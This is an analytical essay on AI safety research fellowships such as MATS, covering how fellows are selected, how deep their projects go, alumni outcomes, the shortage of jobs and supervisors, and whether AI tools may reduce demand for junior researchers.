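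Range restriction would be worse at MATS. Suppose a selection score had a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and both followed a bell curve. The correlation would be about 0.33 among the top half and about 0.21 among the top 4.3%. MATS could therefore learn little from a weak correlation among fellows about whether its selection worked. It would need to track rejected applicants too, or admit some people at random from just below the admission cutoff.

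Some mentors select trainees through a trial period. For the winter 2023-24 program, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, accepted 30 people into a month of remote training that ended in a short research project, and 10 of them went on to the main program. Performance in a trial is harder to fake than an application and closer to the work itself, but the trial is expensive, and two-thirds of the participants had to stop there.

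### Are the projects too shallow?

Research quality is even harder to track than trainee quality. In winter 2023-24, MATS alumni graded the scholars' research plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100, but a score from one cohort can't show a trend.

Critics have had to rely on their own observations. During the November exchange, a MATS mentor who had walked around the latest cohort's poster session said that a large majority of the projects seemed fairly shallow. The mentor granted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but said few of the projects seemed to be heading in that direction. The mentor didn't think concern about existential risk was the main thing to look for in technical researchers, and cared more about whether they wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works.

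The mentor blamed incentives. Even when mentors want fellows to spend time thinking, a fellow's career benefits most from a project that others easily recognize as an achievement. *Applying to MATS* explains that the program itself requires a poster for its research symposium, which members of the AI safety community attend. At the end of the winter 2023-24 program, over 60% of scholars named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, and fellows in that position have good reason to choose publishable projects.

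A poster made after three months may not represent fellows' later work. In the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, many scholars said the extension was often the only place where they produced work others could assess. MATS staff have said they expect more impact from scholars' later careers than from their research during the program, and that some mentors put less emphasis on results so that scholars can change direction often and develop taste. But fellows have to compete for the extension, so they still face some pressure to produce results they can show.

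The mentor at the poster session had spent a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. The internship produced little except some blog posts, but the mentor thought it had probably encouraged deeper thinking later, and picked fellows for the next cohort who seemed happy to spend their time that way. Such positions appear to be rare. An applicant with no technical background reported great difficulty finding a mentor who offered one, because most seemed to want help testing specific hypotheses.

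Because MATS chooses mentors first and then fellows to suit them, the choice of mentors largely determines what a cohort works on. A critic named Jeremy accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd answered that the complaint concerned two mentors, that an expert committee and feedback from past scholars had informed the decision, and that MATS had offered the two mentors help with hiring. Jeremy then called MATS the most impressively run organization they had encountered, but still said it had a responsibility to set better priorities than the field as a whole.

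If fellows also defer to their mentors, a narrow choice of mentors does more damage. In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS said that scholars spend far more time with one another than with their mentors, and that several had switched mentors when their interests diverged. These safeguards are sensible but work best when a cohort contains real disagreement. In winter 2023-24, interpretability featured in 52% of the final presentations. Rocket and colleagues planned to reduce interpretability's dominance and set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. A commenter who had criticized the concentration at the time said that MATS had moved away from it, and thought better of the program as a result.

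Others would start much earlier, with the introductory course. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 postmortem recalled a post by Richard Ngo, who designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum that many newcomers have used. Ngo reportedly regretted making it so accessible, and would now include problem sets hard enough to put most people off. Such problems are difficult to bluff through and would discourage people who want the credential more than the subject. They would also turn away some of the able outsiders Kidd's case for growth depends on, and no program would have a record of who they were.

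## Are there enough mentors and jobs for the people being trained?

Even programs that select and teach well may train people the field can't mentor or employ. In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS pointed out that three alumni had started teams or organizations that were taking on other researchers. It expected the new interest in AI to bring more employers and funders. It also counted alumni who went back to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work there or gained skills that could get them an alignment job later.

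That last standard is reasonable but very hard to fail. Someone who looks for a safety job for a year, gives up and becomes an ordinary machine learning engineer has probably still gained useful skills.

One of the three organizations was Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that Apollo's job applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organizations. He guessed, without a solid method, that there were between 2 and 20 capable people for every place. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting work, and the high one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He wanted organizations to hire at least half of all MATS scholars straight after the program, and thought the field was far from doing so.

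Hobbhahn expected little to be lost if organizations failed, because many of their staff would otherwise not have worked on safety at all. Some people objected that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work and will find jobs anyway. He answered that nobody can reliably identify them in advance, and that the same argument could justify stopping growth at any size.

Ajeya Cotra, who then handled technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replied that she was the only person there working mainly on those grants. In her experience, new organizations with young founders often brought complications that other grants didn't. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training. This is sensible for any single grant, but it makes trainees easier to fund than the employers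 they will need.

### How many fellows for each new post?

The programs have grown a great deal since then. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Zurek also reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from Zurek's then-unpublished research.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 600 technical and 500 non-technical posts, based on each organization's team page, LinkedIn and publications. The number of technical posts was growing 21% a year. At that rate, the field adds about 126 a year, or one for every 16 to 20 fellows.

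This comparison is probably too harsh, because the fellows seem to include people training for policy work, and non-technical jobs were growing faster, at about 30% a year. The growth rates are also uncertain, because they come from curves fitted to data that count each organization's present staff from its founding, which hides any growth within organizations. McAleese's totals of 400 for 2022 and 1,100 for 2025 imply growth of about 40% a year, but that is probably too high, since the later count included more organizations.

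| Posts counted | Yearly growth | Net new posts | Fellows per new post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 technical | 21% | 126 | 16–20 |
| 600 technical, 500 non-technical | 21% and 30% | 276 | 7–9 |
| 1,100 in total | 40% | 440 | 5–6 |

These ratios don't measure a fellow's odds of finding work, because some fellows go on to another fellowship, return to a degree, or already have jobs. The growth figures also leave out replacement hiring. If a tenth of the 1,100 people left each year, for instance, employers would have another 110 posts to fill.

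The count is probably too low, partly because it misses some academics. It also lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, numbers that several commenters thought were too small. Based on how McAleese had revised earlier estimates, one commenter suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher. Even with twice as many posts, there would be more fellows than new posts in every row of the table.

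### What happened to earlier fellows?

Surveys of alumni show much better results. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 78% of the 72 who answered were working on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship in it. The other 29% were doing independent research. Hobbhahn considered independent research a temporary solution for a small number of people, because few people with a family or an established career will take the risk. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

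The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, so about 85 people didn't answer. If none of them worked on alignment, the share of all alumni who did would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. The true share is probably somewhere in between, but people whose careers are going well tend to be more willing to answer such a survey.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, including MATS. Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, but used no formal definition and described the judgment as "eyeballing it a bit". The sample contains only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field have less reason to list it.

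Clay also found that 11% had done another fellowship afterward. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for the ERA fellowship. A commenter saw nothing wrong with this, since some people may need six months rather than three to change careers. But each repeat fellowship takes up a place and a mentor's time that could have gone to someone new.

Neither dataset has a comparison group. A fellowship that chose only people who were certain to get safety jobs anyway would have excellent results without helping anyone. MATS asked alumni whether their publications would have happened without the program, and 78% said they "possibly" or "probably" would not have. That is some evidence of an effect, but "possibly" is a weak answer, and the respondents were guessing what they would have done otherwise.

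Past results may also be a poor guide to 2026 because earlier cohorts were much smaller. If 80% of 2,000 fellows stayed in the field, that would be 1,600 people, more than McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Unless the field is far larger than his count, either many of them will have to stay as students, grantees or repeat fellows, or a smaller share will stay.

### Why can't employers take more beginners?

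John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organizations told him they had too few senior people to supervise new staff. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organization with money for more staff may still be unable to use them well. Employers respond by hiring only people who need very little supervision.

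A hiring mistake does more harm when supervision is scarce, so employers rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a researcher they trust. A fellowship is therefore valuable even to someone who learns little from it, because a known researcher has watched them work for three months. People without a fellowship have a harder time getting in.

Teichman's findings are impressions from interviews, few of which were with people at governance organizations. They don't show how many more jobs there would be if there were enough supervisors. Some larger organizations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

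Mentors for the fellowships themselves seem surprisingly plentiful. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS. They asked for 223 scholars in total, while MATS expected to take 80. For the following program, 115 people applied to mentor.

These findings are compatible because mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than employing someone. MATS pays the stipend and provides a research manager, and the arrangement ends after a few months. An employer has to pay a salary and supervise the person for as long as they stay.

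Not everyone who is willing to mentor can do it well. Twelve advisors rated the mentor applicants out of 10, and MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7, along with some who scored between 5 and 7 and added variety. It accepted 38 mentors in all but filled only 77 of the 80 scholar places, partly because some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS had offered them.

If short-term mentors are easier to find than permanent supervisors, programs can expand faster than employers. Hobbhahn responded to the shortage by saying that "great mentors don't fall from the sky". He thought many fairly junior people could already mentor well, especially those who had managed staff elsewhere, and that new organizations would give them the chance to learn. That could work, but the first people they supervise would have less experienced mentors.

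### Why do posts stay open with hundreds of applicants?

One organization received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Other employers also report hundreds of applications for posts they struggle to fill. Research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified people, but vacancies for program managers, operations staff and other generalists may attract five or fewer.

According to Zurek, these jobs need a combination of qualities that few people have. A head of operations should have run something before and also understand AI safety well enough to set priorities. Most candidates have only one of the two. People usually learn about the field through a fellowship, but fellowships select for research ability, so a good manager with no research background may never get in. There are about 20 research fellowships, while the seven or so for other kinds of work train only about 300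 people a year.

Grantmakers and research managers are also scarce. AI safety has only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide. Zurek says research managers are particularly hard to find, although they don't have to be great researchers. Each one could let an organization take on several juniors, so the shortage of research managers may be the most useful one to fix.

Employers may be causing some of the shortage themselves. When Zurek wrote that almost nobody outside the AI safety community had experience in field-building, a commenter replied that environmental, labor and health movements had been doing it for decades. One experienced professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A hiring manager said they routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance.

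Employers have some reason for caution, though. One found that people with impressive operations resumes did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. If resumes are this unreliable, they aren't enough to conclude that good candidates are missing or that rejected applicants were qualified.

### Is AI replacing junior researchers?

Teichman's interviewees expected demand to fall within two to five years for junior technical staff who mainly carry out other people's plans. They said senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools because they noticed badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it uncritically and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers still mostly wanted Iterators, who run experiments on existing agendas, but a majority of the technical organizations expected Connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable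 within two years.

AI progress since then has made this more likely. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could choose experiments as well as human experts. In each attempt, a model or expert received one of eight AI research problems, proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote all the code and ran the experiments for both. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

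Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The result matters for training programs because much of a fellow's work is designing experiments and learning from them. Even the human experts in the study didn't need a junior engineer. But the models were given the problems and a quick, reliable way to score their solutions, so the study didn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two models became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too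 few to be sure of the drop.

None of the 540 model submissions checked for originality had a genuinely invented component. The human submissions had none either, so this doesn't show an advantage for people.

Models do worse when they have to compare research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. A human researcher would get an estimated 77%. Newer models have come out since that test in August, and researchers' preferences may not predict which research will matter.

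*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) concludes that funders should stop paying for more capacity to carry out research and should support senior judgment instead. But senior researchers usually start as junior ones, so if employers stop hiring beginners because AI does their work more cheaply, fewer people will gain the experience to become supervisors. Cheaper experiments might instead lead organizations to run many more of them and hire people to direct the work. The tests measure what AI can do, but there is no good count of how many junior safety jobs it has replaced.

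### What could programs do differently?

Some remedies would help employers judge candidates. Teichman's interviewees wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Some wanted more time to observe people, because three months often isn't enough to tell whether someone works well independently or only under close supervision. Others preferred four-week trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. Better screening would reduce the risk of a bad hire, but it wouldn't give employers more supervisors.

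Other programs try to train the people who are missing. MATS (2026) added its track for founders and field-builders that autumn, and the Generator Residency, a three-month program for generalists, planned for 15 to 30 people in its first summer. Both are far smaller than the research fellowships. Zurek thinks more research programs would still be useful if they recruited senior people or filled specific gaps.

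Hobbhahn's proposal to found more organizations has become harder to assess. In 2023 he said that plenty of good operations people wanted to enter the field, but Zurek lists senior operations staff among the hardest people to hire. Zurek guessed that the field could use more founders but found no solid evidence of a shortage, and said it might have enough founders but too little infrastructure to support them. New organizations would create jobs, but they would also compete for the same experienced managers.

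Rejected applicants bear much of the burden of competition. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's record, lists 22 hours spent on a MATS application that reached a work test but led to no offer. Thirteen of those hours went into applications to particular mentors. The applicant could reuse some of the answers elsewhere, since many fellowships ask similar questions.

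Shorter applications also take a lot of time in total. The fellowship behind *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* estimates that it accepts about 3.5% of applicants, so it rejects about 28 people for each one it takes. If each of them spent four hours applying, rejected applicants would spend about 110 hours in total for every place filled. Applying can still be worthwhile for someone who would benefit greatly from a place, but repeated rejection may drive capable people out of the field.

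Programs could waste less of this effort. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, last updated in September 2026, compares rejection letters from more than 20 organizations. Almost all advise people to reapply, and nearly half recommend BlueDot, which is frustrating for applicants who have already taken its courses. ML4Good does better because it has seven versions of its letter for different situations. For example, it invites overqualified applicants to teach and puts those who narrowly missed a place on a waiting list.

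Programs could also pass strong rejected candidates directly to one another, or let them skip the first stage of another program's application. The programs would have to trust each other's judgment and comply with data-protection law. Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so sharing candidates could fill some empty places, though the extra fellows would also need jobs.
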